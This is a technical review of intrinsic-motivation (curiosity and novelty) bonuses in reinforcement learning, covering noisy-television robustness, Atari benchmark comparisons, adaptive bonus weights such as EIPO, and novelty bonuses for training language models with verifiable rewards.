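In the last version, the agent with ordinary BYOL-Explore repeatedly chose to do nothing, because that produced the noise. The hindsight version also explored most of the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, where BYOL-Explore made almost no progress without task reward. Without sticky actions the two did equally well, so the protection didn't reduce performance there. The hindsight version requires two more networks than ordinary prediction error.

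The method still worked with all three kinds of maze noise, but most of these results come from only three runs each. In a wider test on ten hard games with sticky actions, the hindsight version did better on the large majority of games, with one run per game.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's proposal from 1991, to reward improvement in the predictions instead of their error, also has a modern version. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call theirs *Learning Progress Monitoring*. Instead of running an old copy of the model alongside the new one, they train a second network to predict how large the old model's error would have been. The bonus is

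bonus = (predicted log error of the old model) − (log error of the current model)

If the old model's expected squared error was 0.10 and the current model's is 0.08, the bonus is ln(0.10/0.08) = 0.22. For static, the two errors are the same on average, so the bonus averages zero from the start, though it fluctuates from step to step.

Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends only on the proportional reduction in error. Reducing an error from 0.0010 to 0.0008 also earns 0.22, so the agent can keep earning a substantial bonus by refining predictions that are already very good.

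Hou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the noise, an idealised version of the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and is zero when there is nothing to learn. This rules out a small bonus when the gain is large, but it is weaker than their description of the bonus as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, because the bonus can still be large when the gain is small.

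In one test, a model learned to predict the second of two pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same picture of a 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The new bonus reached zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The bonus that subtracts predicted noise took about 400 steps and differed between the two kinds until then, so an agent would have favoured the random pairs for a while.

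Hou and colleagues then used a 3D maze with 2,176 states. With a wall of static, their agent visited 1,434 states on average, and with random photographs on demand it visited 1,340. In both cases it visited more states than any rival. In the maze without noise it visited about 1,269, slightly fewer than the best rival. Static should not help an agent explore, so the higher figure with static suggests that differences of a hundred states or so may be due to chance.

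The method's drawback is clearest in a version of Mountain Car where the agent could take an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of the environment that agents covered, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
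| Prediction error in Pathak and colleagues' features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Without noise, four of the six other methods in the full comparison covered more than Learning Progress Monitoring. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring came first, but its lead over the ensemble was small compared with the variation between its runs. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues failed with this noise, although it had been the most robust in their own tests. A bonus can therefore pass one noise test and fail another, and each group chose the noise for testing its own method.

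### Whether a better world model solves the problem

An agent's *world model* is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. It might seem that a much better one would end the problem, since a good enough model would rarely be surprised. For ordinary prediction error this is wrong. The average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = (predicted average − true average)² + variance of the outcome

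Training reduces only the learnable part of the error. Suppose a new corridor has a learnable error of 0.50 and no noise, and a television has a learnable error of 0.10 and a variance of 0.25. At first the bonus is 0.50 for the corridor and 0.35 for the television, so the agent prefers the corridor. Once the model has removed nine tenths of the learnable error, the bonus is 0.05 for the corridor and 0.26 for the television. As the learnable error approaches zero, randomness becomes the only source of the bonus. If the program also rescales the bonus to keep its typical size constant, the television's bonus grows back to full size.

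A better model helps when the randomness is only apparent. Burda and colleagues note that a weak model, a poor learning method or missing information can trap an agent in the same way as true randomness. A bouncing ball is a noisy television only until the agent can work out its path. But some processes remain unpredictable in practice even though they follow fixed rules. For example, no practical model can predict an encrypted video without the key.

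The corrected bonuses should benefit more from a better model, because it would learn sooner how much of its error is noise. But they still don't distinguish useful knowledge from useless knowledge. A channel that showed an endless series of new documentaries would always offer something to learn, and a stronger model would learn more from it. A bonus for learning progress would keep the agent watching even if nothing it learned helped with the task. The score that Lidayan and colleagues built from prediction error has a maximum, which limits this problem.

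All these experiments used fairly small networks that learned within the game or maze. They don't measure how a language-model agent or a large pretrained world model would behave, and such a system might recognise static at first sight.

### People among random pictures

Many researchers have assumed that people don't have this problem, since few of us would watch static for long. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with a game that had a random region in the middle.

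The game had 61 states, each shown as a picture with three disks below it, and participants moved by choosing a disk. Six states formed a path to the goals. A wrong move from the path led to one of two trap states, and from there participants had to go back to the beginning. In the fourth state on the path, one disk led to one of 50 other pictures, chosen at random. From each of these, one disk led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 at random. None of the 50 pictures gave a reward.

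Participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. They didn't know that the path almost always led to the same one. The researchers randomly assigned that goal's value for each participant. Participants who found 2 francs had good reason to keep searching, but there was nothing better to find after 4 francs. The researchers recruited 63 people and analysed results from 57, with 21 in the 2-franc group, 19 in the 3-franc group and 17 in the 4-franc group.

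Participants who had found less spent more time in the random region over the remaining four rounds. The 2-franc group's searches didn't get shorter from round to round, though the evidence for this is moderate, since the data were 3.7 times as likely with no trend as with one. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the region, even though they had already found the best goal.

The participants generally knew the way to the goal. When asked afterwards to draw connections between the pictures, at least 75% got each step of the route right, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route correctly. About 28% connected the path to the one random picture in the test, and half of these had never made that move.

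To find out what drove the search, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning programs to the participants' choices. They differed only in their bonus, which was for novelty, surprise or information gain, or was absent. In the random region, the three bonuses behave differently:

- Surprise doesn't fade. Each jump leads to one of 50 equally likely pictures, which is worth log₂ 50 = 5.6 bits even to someone who understands the region perfectly.
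- Information gain fades once a person has worked out that the jumps are random.
- Novelty, which here means how rarely a picture has appeared, fades slowly, because the visits are spread over 50 pictures. After 100 random jumps, a person has seen each picture only twice on average.

The researchers fitted each program to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty best explained most participants' choices and came first in all three groups. Information gain was second. The novelty program predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

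The 2-franc group searched steadily, which counts against information gain, because an ideal agent seeking information would have searched less as it learned. The case against surprise is less direct. The surprise program also reproduced several of the main patterns, but the novelty program matched people more closely over 43 measures of behaviour. The researchers regard the programs, which have about 30 adjustable numbers, as summaries of the data and don't claim that people think this way. Five rounds are also too few to tell whether the attraction would have lasted or was only fading slowly, as a novelty bonus would.

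Participants had to act to see each new picture in the random region, so it was more like changing channels than watching static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to endless scrolling on social media, where people keep looking for new videos even when they clearly have better things to do. But the game didn't penalize time or moves, so it can't show how much reward people would give up to see another picture.

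## Comparisons across games of fixed, fading and adjusted bonuses

Researchers usually use Atari games to measure how often bonuses help, because the games were made to entertain people, not to test bonuses. There are about 60 of them, and one program can learn them all. The largest comparisons date from 2019 to 2022. In 2025 and 2026, researchers revisited some of their conclusions, mostly with simulated robots and small grids.

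### Four bonuses in sixty games

By 2019, agents with bonuses had raised the best scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* from almost nothing to thousands of points. But researchers had used different learning programs and amounts of training, so it was hard to tell how much of the gain came from the bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* varied only the exploration method. Every agent used Rainbow, a strong learning program for Atari, and played for 200 million frames, about 39 days at normal speed. The researchers chose the settings for each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was usual, and kept the same settings for other games.

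The baseline agent explored only by acting at random. All its actions were random at first, and 1% were random after the first million frames. The agents with bonuses also took random actions on this schedule. Another agent had no bonus and explored through *noisy networks*, which add random noise to the weights of the agent's network.

The 2019 study covered *Montezuma's Revenge* and about ten other games. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) extended it to 60 games. The table gives final scores for a few of them.

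| Game | Random action only | RND | Pseudo-counts | Prediction error in Pathak and colleagues' features | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| *Seaquest* | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
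| *Chopper Command* | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 11,595 | 9,556 |
| *Enduro* | 2,153 | 2,176 | 2,185 | 32 | 2,264 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and pseudo-counts raised the score more than sixfold. *Gravitar*, *Private Eye* and *Venture* are also considered hard to explore, but the bonuses gave no clear advantage on them, and on *Gravitar* random action did much better than the bonuses. In some easy games, bonuses greatly reduced the score. RND lowered it by almost four fifths on *Chopper Command*, and prediction error eliminated nearly all of it on *Enduro*.

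Across all 60 games, RND outscored random action in 25, the PixelCNN version of pseudo-counts in 24, prediction error in 22 and the original pseudo-counts in 18. Noisy networks did so in 44. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a bonus that helped in general would have beaten random action in more than half the games. Ali Taïga and colleagues also found that the methods that did best on *Montezuma's Revenge* tended to do worse across the whole set.

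### Tuning, training time and the learning program

The bonuses may have done poorly because the researchers had tuned them on a game that needs an unusual amount of exploration. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned RND and the original pseudo-counts on five games where exploration is less of a problem. Pseudo-counts then did better on *Seaquest*, one of the five, but neither bonus did better on easy games outside that group.

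This test was limited. For RND, the new search picked the same bonus weight as the old one, so nothing changed. For both bonuses, the selected weight was the lowest the researchers tried. A lower weight might have done better, and the best weight for easy games could be zero.

Longer training didn't make the bonuses more effective either. When the researchers extended some runs to a billion frames, scores kept rising in the easier games, whatever the method. In the hard games they levelled off or fell, except that RND kept improving on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The researchers suggest that the bonuses may have collapsed once the agents stopped making progress. If so, a bonus that shrinks by itself can run out while there is still reward to find.

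The researchers suggest that Rainbow may have removed part of the need for a bonus. Rainbow stores past experience and replays surprising moments more often than ordinary ones. If the agent finds a rare reward once by chance, it can learn from that moment many times without a bonus to send it back. Researchers had labelled games such as *Gravitar* hard because an older, weaker program failed at them when it explored by acting at random. The explanation fits the theory that a bonus makes up for a particular limitation of the agent, but the researchers who proposed it didn't test it by running Rainbow without the replay.

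The study may have slightly understated how well RND performs, because it used only the bonus and left out other parts of Burda and colleagues' program that had contributed a lot to their scores.

### No single weight for every game

Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022), found the same pattern in 61 games with a different learning algorithm, PPO. They measured the probability that one method scores higher than another, calculated over all games and repeated runs, where 0.5 means that neither is better. RND's probability of scoring higher than an agent with task reward alone was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52).

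An average like this can hide large gains and large losses that depend on the choice of β. Chen and colleagues therefore tried several values on a handful of games. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward helped a lot on *James Bond* but hurt on *Yars' Revenge*. No value helped on every game, and a game's reputation for being easy or hard to explore was a poor guide to choosing β. *James Bond* is considered easy to explore, yet a high weight did better there than a low one.

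The best weight can also depend on the learning algorithm. *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) searched for the best fixed weight for two algorithms in two environments. In Crafter, a survival game, the best weight was 0.005 for one algorithm and 0.001 for the other. In a set of small grids, it was 0.0025 for both. Each value comes from a single run, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they show why a designer can't just copy a weight from another paper.

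### How EIPO adjusts the weight

Chen and colleagues' method, *Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization* (EIPO), sets the bonus's weight during training. It starts from the constraint that the agent may pursue the bonus but must collect as much task reward as the best possible policy would. If training could enforce this exactly, the bonus would only decide between policies that are equally good at the task, so it would leave the best policy intact, as potential-based shaping does.

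Nobody knows in advance how much task reward the best policy would collect. EIPO replaces that unknown amount with what a second policy collects at present. It trains two policies side by side. The *task policy* learns from task reward alone, and the *mixed policy* learns from

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

where α is a number that the program adjusts. (The bonus here already includes the designer's starting weight.) Multiplying every reward by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best, so this is equivalent to multiplying the bonus by 1/(1 + α). With α = 0 the bonus has its full weight, with α = 1 it has half, and with α = 9 it has a tenth.

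Training goes round a loop:

1. The task policy plays, and the program uses its games to improve the mixed policy.
2. When the mixed policy stops improving, the program compares the task reward that the two policies collect, and adjusts α.
3. The mixed policy plays, and the program uses its games to improve the task policy.
4. When the task policy stops catching up, the loop starts again.

The rule for the second step is

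new α = old α − step size × (task reward of the mixed policy − task reward of the task policy)

Suppose α is 1, the step size is 0.5, and the mixed policy collects a task reward of 6 while the task policy collects 8. The bonus seems to be reducing task reward, so α rises to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the bonus drops from a half to a third of its full weight. If the mixed policy later collects 9 and the task policy still collects 8, α falls to 1.5 and the bonus rises to 0.4 of its full weight.

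Each policy learns from the other's games, so the task policy also learns whatever the mixed policy discovers. This works only while the two behave similarly, so the program limits its updates.

Since α can't be negative, the bonus's weight never rises above the designer's starting value. It also never quite reaches zero. If neither policy has found any task reward, the difference in task reward between them is zero and the rule leaves α unchanged.

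### The corridor and the 61 games

Chen and colleagues first tried EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor along the bottom. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at the goal. Red dots appeared in new places along the corridor in each episode, so they stayed a little unfamiliar and kept producing an RND bonus.

The agent with ordinary RND pursued the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus. The agent with no bonus did slightly worse than EIPO, possibly because it never found the goal in some runs. Under EIPO, α fell for roughly the first half million steps, which gave the bonus more weight. α then levelled off while the agent was finding the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

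On the 61 Atari games, EIPO used RND as its bonus. Chen and colleagues also tested a decay schedule that reduced the bonus's weight linearly during training.

| Comparison | Chance that the method named first scores higher |
|---|---|
| RND against task reward alone | 0.49 |
| EIPO against task reward alone | 0.65 |
| EIPO against the decay schedule | 0.59 |

The interval for EIPO against task reward alone runs from 0.62 to 0.67, so the advantage is real, but an agent with no bonus would win about a third of the time. The measure does not account for the size of each win.

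RND with a decaying bonus did better than ordinary RND. EIPO did moderately better than the decay schedule, but the schedule was the same for every game, and choosing one for each game might close the gap. Chen and colleagues made a similar check for fixed weights, though only in a few games, and EIPO still did better than RND with the best weight for each game.

Most Atari games need little exploration, so a method could score well in this comparison without exploring. To rule this out, the researchers looked separately at the games where RND had outscored training on task reward alone. The table gives average scores relative to the agent without a bonus.

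| Method | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 385 | 86 to 757 |
| RND with rescaled task reward | 427 | 87 to 852 |
| Decay schedule | 384 | 84 to 753 |
| Separate exploring policy | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| EIPO | 436 | 109 to 875 |

Averages in the hundreds probably come from one or two games in which the agent without a bonus scored next to nothing. The intervals are too wide to rank four of the five methods, but the figures show that both EIPO and the decay schedule kept the benefit of the bonus in the games where that benefit was largest. The result for the decay schedule agrees with Forbes and colleagues' later finding that fading the bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* brought no improvement over ordinary RND.

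### When the weight goes back up

In most games α rose over training, moving weight from the bonus towards the task reward, as a designer using a decay schedule would expect. But the path of α differed a lot between games, and in some games it fell. On *Carnival*, the agent's score jumped near the end of training while α was falling. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that some games need more exploration late in training, which no ordinary schedule would provide.

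A lucky discovery by the mixed policy could also explain the *Carnival* result. The rule lowers α whenever the mixed policy collects more task reward than the task policy, so such a discovery would have made the mixed policy's score jump and α fall as a result. Repeating the run with α held constant would show whether the extra exploration caused the jump.

EIPO's advantage may also depend on the bonus. When Chen and colleagues replaced RND with Pathak and colleagues' prediction-error bonus and kept the other settings, the gains were less consistent. Either that bonus is worse, or EIPO has its own settings that need tuning for each bonus, in which case it would save less work than intended.

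### The policy that serves as the standard

A later paper from the same laboratory, *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025), found a more basic weakness when it tested EIPO on 29 tasks with simulated robots. Experts had designed the extra rewards by hand to guide each robot through its task, not to reward novelty. EIPO did better than an agent trained on the task reward alone, but not better than one trained only on the experts' rewards.

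EIPO's constraint is easy to satisfy when the task policy rarely succeeds, because the mixed policy only has to do as well as the task policy. HEPO, a method by Lee and colleagues, instead requires the mixed policy to do as well as a policy trained on the extra rewards alone, and has both policies collect data at the same time rather than in turns. HEPO beat the agent trained only on the experts' rewards with a probability of 0.62. Potential-based shaping did no better than task reward alone, despite its guarantees.

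For the same study, twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Some of these rewards were poor, and two had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where the experts' reward gives 1, training on the students' rewards reached 0.44 with the ordinary method and 0.94 with HEPO.

These results give more reason to change EIPO for hand-designed rewards than for curiosity bonuses. A policy that only chases novelty is often a poor standard for comparison. In the corridor, it would spend its time among the red dots, so almost any policy would match it at the task. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, it might set a higher standard than a task policy that never finds a reward. A designer who adjusts a bonus by comparing two policies therefore has to judge which one is likely to perform well at the task.

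### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

EIPO still produces a mixed policy trained to seek the bonus. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, tested one remedy, which was to give the bonus only to a separate exploring policy. That policy also received task reward. A second, exploiting policy learned from the exploring policy's data, and only the exploiting policy was evaluated in the final test. The paper describes a similar 2021 method by Whitney and colleagues, in which the exploring policy learned from the bonus alone and the agent acted on a combination of the two policies.

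One of their tests was similar to Osband and colleagues' boat problem, with a reward always in the far corner. The other was a hallway with the goal partway along and empty cells beyond it. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and 1 more for every ten steps it stayed there. A novelty bonus first helps the agent find the goal, then draws it away to the empty cells.

The experiments varied β from 0.01 to 100 and changed how fast the bonus faded. For a count-based bonus, the speed depended on how much each visit added to the count N. If a visit adds 100, the bonus 1/√N falls to 0.1 after one visit. If it adds 0.01, this takes 10,000 visits. Agents with a single policy often learned nothing when either setting was wrong. A bonus that faded slowly disrupted training, and one that faded quickly had too little effect. Agents with separate policies learned over a wider range of settings in the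 boat problem, but every method remained sensitive to the settings in the hallway.

The table gives task reward averaged over training, with β = 1 and count-based bonuses. The single policies and the first pair of separate policies use the same learning method. The second pair uses Q-learning for the exploiting policy.

| Task | One policy, no bonus | One policy, bonus | Separate policies | Separate policies, Q-learning |
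|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, 10 by 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Boat, 20 by 20 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Boat, 30 by 30 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hallway, 20 cells each side of the goal | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Hallway, 30 cells each side of the goal | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Separation helped in some tasks and hurt in others. In a few, it reached high rewards with up to 40% less experience than the best single policy. But in the longest hallway, the agent with no bonus did best of these four.

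Schäfer and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference between the two policies. The exploiting policy has to learn from data collected by the exploring policy. If the exploiting policy stands still at the goal and the exploring policy rarely does, the data contain little information about the value of standing still. The difference grew when the exploring policy received no task reward. The exploiting policy still solved the small boat problem, which the exploring policy never did well at, but struggled in a hallway.

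Penalizing differences between the policies made training steadier, but it probably also prevents exploration in games like *Montezuma's Revenge*. The task policy there has found no reward and hardly explores, and the penalty keeps the exploring policy close to it. In Chen and colleagues' table, the method with a separate exploring policy used such a penalty and scored 1.5, while plain RND scored 385.

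*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) continues this line of work with one *base* policy and several exploring policies. Each exploring policy starts as a copy of the base and takes a few training steps towards its own bonus. The program then adjusts the base so that taking those steps from it leads to high task reward. In the paper's illustration with two adjustable numbers, the base settles some distance from the best policy for the task, and the steps towards the bonus carry it the rest of the way. Skipping those steps at the end of training would therefore leave a worse policy, even though the program used only task reward to evaluate policies.

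### A family of policies with different weights

A designer can also avoid choosing a single bonus weight by training many policies at once, each with its own weight. The 2020 agent Never Give Up trained policies that differed in bonus weight and in how steeply they discounted future rewards. One policy had a weight of zero, but it could still use discoveries made by the others because the policies shared what they learned.

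*Agent57* (2020) added a controller that chose which policy to play next based on the policies' recent scores. Early in training, it might choose a policy with a large curiosity bonus and a short time horizon, and later one with little or no bonus and a longer horizon. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari set, including *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*.

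*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57's score on *Alien* rose from 3,094 after 1 billion frames to 252,890 after 90 billion, and its score on *Amidar* rose from 330 to 28,671. Playing 90 billion frames would take a person about 48 years without sleep. The same paper introduced a successor, MEME, which scored 83,683 on *Alien* and 14,369 on *Amidar* after 1 billion frames.

These agents differ from Rainbow and PPO in many ways besides the bonus, so we can't tell from their scores how much the family of weights contributed. But the scores are stronger evidence that one program can handle both kinds of game than anything in the earlier comparisons. The agents keep using the bonus as long as it produces results, and they always have a policy available that has never received it.

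### Weights that vary with the state

Using the same bonus weight everywhere can't be right for an agent that knows one part of a building well and another part hardly at all. In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) trained a small network to choose a weight between 0.1 and 2 for each state. The network learns to make the weighted bonus rise and fall with the task reward the agent collects afterwards. A room where surprises tend to come before success gets a higher weight than one where they don't.

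The bonus was prediction error, rescaled so that its typical size stayed about the same throughout training, so with a fixed weight it hardly faded. In two grid tasks with doors, the learned weights stayed near their starting value at first, then spread out, and by the end nearly all had dropped to the minimum of 0.1 without a preset schedule. Agents with learned weights learned faster and more steadily than agents with fixed weights in four out of five tasks.

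The fifth was a large empty room with a reward in one square. Almost every attempt ended without reward, so there was almost no variation in reward to correlate with the bonus, and the weights stayed at their initial values. The agent still learned, but no better than with a fixed weight. EIPO's rule has the same difficulty, which arises in the tasks for which designers add bonuses.

The method also can't determine whether exploring led to the reward. A state just before the goal will be followed by reward whether or not anything there is worth exploring. If surprises are common near the goal, the network may raise the weight there even if exploring there doesn't help.

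### Schedules found by evolution

A computer search might find better decay schedules when researchers choose poor ones. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) tried this with three extra rewards: one for any action that changed something, a count-based bonus for novelty, and one for being close to the goal. Each schedule set the weight of each reward at five points in training. Four search programs evolved schedules over 15 generations, judging each schedule by the task reward of an agent trained from scratch with it. The table shows how agents with the winning schedules scored over ten new training runs, out of a maximum of 1.

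| Schedule | Key and door | Corridor of three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Best evolved schedule for the task | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Worst evolved schedule for the task | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| All three rewards, equal and constant | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Action, then novelty, then closeness | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Closeness, then novelty, then action | 0.00 | 0.63 |

All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the largest of the three weights. In the task with a key, three of the four also ended that way, but the best one had switched to closeness as the largest weight. In the corridor, the two schedules that kept novelty as the largest weight failed completely in seven runs out of ten.

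The top schedules' scores differ only slightly, and each schedule had ten runs, with no significance tests. The published curves also show only each reward's share of the total, so they don't show whether the extra rewards as a whole were fading. That may matter, because two of the searches ended with the same shares in the corridor, yet their agents scored 0.90 and 0.76.

The failures are clearer than the successes. All three hand-written schedules scored zero in at least one task where an agent with no bonus did well. Two of the three bonuses never fade by themselves, and both stop when the agent finishes the task. The agent could collect more of either bonus by never finishing, which may explain the failures.

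### Ending the bonus by calendar or by result

A decay schedule lowers the bonus's weight as training time passes, whereas EIPO lowers it based on the agent's results. Suppose a designer lowers the weight linearly to zero over 100 million frames. In a game where the agent finds the main reward after 2 million frames, the bonus still has 98% of its weight and will distract the agent for a long time. In a game where the reward takes 80 million frames to find, the weight has dropped to 20% by then, and the agent may never find the reward. A rule based on results would keep the weight up in both games until the agent found the reward, then start to lower it.

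EIPO's margin of 0.59 over the decay schedule is the best measure so far of how much adjusting the bonus weight to the game helps across many games. Comparing it with the 0.49 for a fixed bonus suggests that lowering the weight at all helps, and that timing the reduction to the game helps further.

But task reward is a limited guide to when exploration is finished. EIPO's rule measures whether the bonus is reducing the reward that the agent has already learned to get, and can't measure reward that neither policy has found. If both policies have settled on the same mediocre strategy, they collect the same reward and α doesn't change. In the two-arm game, an agent that has only pulled the known arm gets a steady 0.5 per pull, which doesn't show whether the other arm gives 1.

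Methods that adjust the bonus weight according to results also tend to lower it without removing it. EIPO's bonus shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and Nguyen and Nguyen's weights can't go below 0.1. A preset schedule can bring the weight to exactly zero at a chosen point in training. The other way to get an agent with no bonus is to train one from the start, as with EIPO's task policy, the exploiting policy of Schäfer and colleagues, or the zero-weight member of Agent57's family of policies.

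## Trials in the training of language models

Keeping the bonus from influencing the final policy matters more for a language model than for an Atari agent. An Atari agent has learned only its game, so its score reveals most of the damage that a bonus does. A language model begins reinforcement learning with broad knowledge from earlier training, and the task reward usually measures only a small part of it, such as mathematics, so a bonus could damage the rest without lowering the score. Most trials of novelty bonuses for language models date from 2025 and 2026.

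### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a language model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), describes this in the usual terms of states and actions. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), which is added to the text to form the next state. The reward normally comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

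Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, has the model answer each problem several times. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then makes the model more likely to write the correct answers and less likely to write the wrong ones.

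If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As with the boat and the chest, the reward gives no guidance on a very hard problem until the model happens to write a correct answer.

### Why trained models give less varied answers

Researchers measure variety partly with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 27.5%, and its average pass@64 is 98%, because 64 attempts are nearly always enough to solve either one. If training raises its success rate to 95% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises to 47.5%, but average pass@64 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

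Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, looked for this effect during training. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and counted how many problems each had solved at least once. For comparison, they drew the same number of answers from the untrained models. The models in training solved new problems faster at first but eventually fell behind the untrained ones.

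Song and colleagues also found fewer different final answers to problems that the model had never solved, which is surprising because a group of answers that are all wrong gives no learning signal. They conclude that the loss of variety spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones as the model becomes more certain of its answers to both.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, training lowered pass@1 from 36% to 34% but raised pass@64 from 77% to 81%. The trained model solved five questions that the original never solved and failed one that the original had solved, so the gain could be due to chance. Even so, the result differs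 from the large loss that other researchers have found in mathematics.

These results give a designer two reasons to add a bonus. The first is to help the model find correct answers during training, and the bonus is no longer needed once the model has found them. The second is to keep the final model's answers varied, because users may sample many answers and check them. Variety is then part of the goal, so the designer has a reason to reward it until training ends.

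### Why novelty is harder to define for text

Counting exact strings fails as a measure of novelty for language models because almost every long answer is a new string of tokens. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10^50 different strings of only ten tokens. If it changes "therefore" to "so" in a mathematical answer, the string may be one it has never written before, but the mathematics is the same. Counting exact screens in a video game fails for the same reason, whereas an agent that enters a new room in a maze has clearly done something new.

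Rewarding surprise about the next state doesn't help either, because adding a token to a text has a completely predictable result. For the same reason, the environment can't act as a noisy television, but the model can produce an endless supply of its own noise by writing nonsense.

In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) found signs of this problem in a test that involved no training. They had models write a large pool of answers, then used a measure of novelty to choose a few to check. In most cases they found a correct answer after fewer checks than with random choice, but not when the pool was written at high *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. They suspect that the measure picked out incoherent answers, which looked new but were rarely correct.

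The measure used each model's own internal representation of the text, so its quality depended on the model. It did not help the weakest models and sometimes made their results worse, but it almost always helped the strongest. For this kind of bonus, a more capable model can provide a better proxy, though it may also need the bonus less.

### Four measures of novelty

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (June 2026) lists fourteen earlier attempts to make models explore during RLVR. Five use *entropy bonuses*, which reward the model for being less certain about its next token. Several of the others measure, in different ways, whether a whole answer is new.

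**Rare final answers.** Song and colleagues counted only final answers and ignored the reasoning. This is practical in mathematics, where their models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average, even over many samples. Each answer earns the usual count-based bonus of 1/√N, with N counted separately for each problem. They applied the update only to the reasoning and not to the final answer, because otherwise the model could have earned the bonus by attaching an unusual number to the end of any argument.

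**Leverage scores.** Tuyls and colleagues averaged the model's *hidden states*, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes each token. This gives a list of numbers h for each answer, which they compressed to 512. The bonus for an answer is

bonus = hᵀ(λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ)⁻¹h

where the sum covers all the answers in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The score is high if few answers in the group point in the same direction as h. Suppose seven answers have identical features, an eighth has features at right angles to them, all the lists have length 1 and λ = 0.1. Each of the seven gets 1/7.1 = 0.14 and the eighth gets 1/1.1 = 0.91.

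**Distance between sentence embeddings.** *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used a small separate model to turn text into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It compared the embedding of each correct answer with those of the other answers in its group and of up to six recent correct answers to the same problem. The bonus was 1 minus the highest similarity, so an answer whose closest match had a similarity of 0.9 got a bonus of 0.1.

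Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, applied RND to hidden states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network and averaged the three errors. Because the hidden states change while the model trains, a familiar answer can look somewhat new again.

The measures differ in what they remember, and so in whether the bonus ends by itself.

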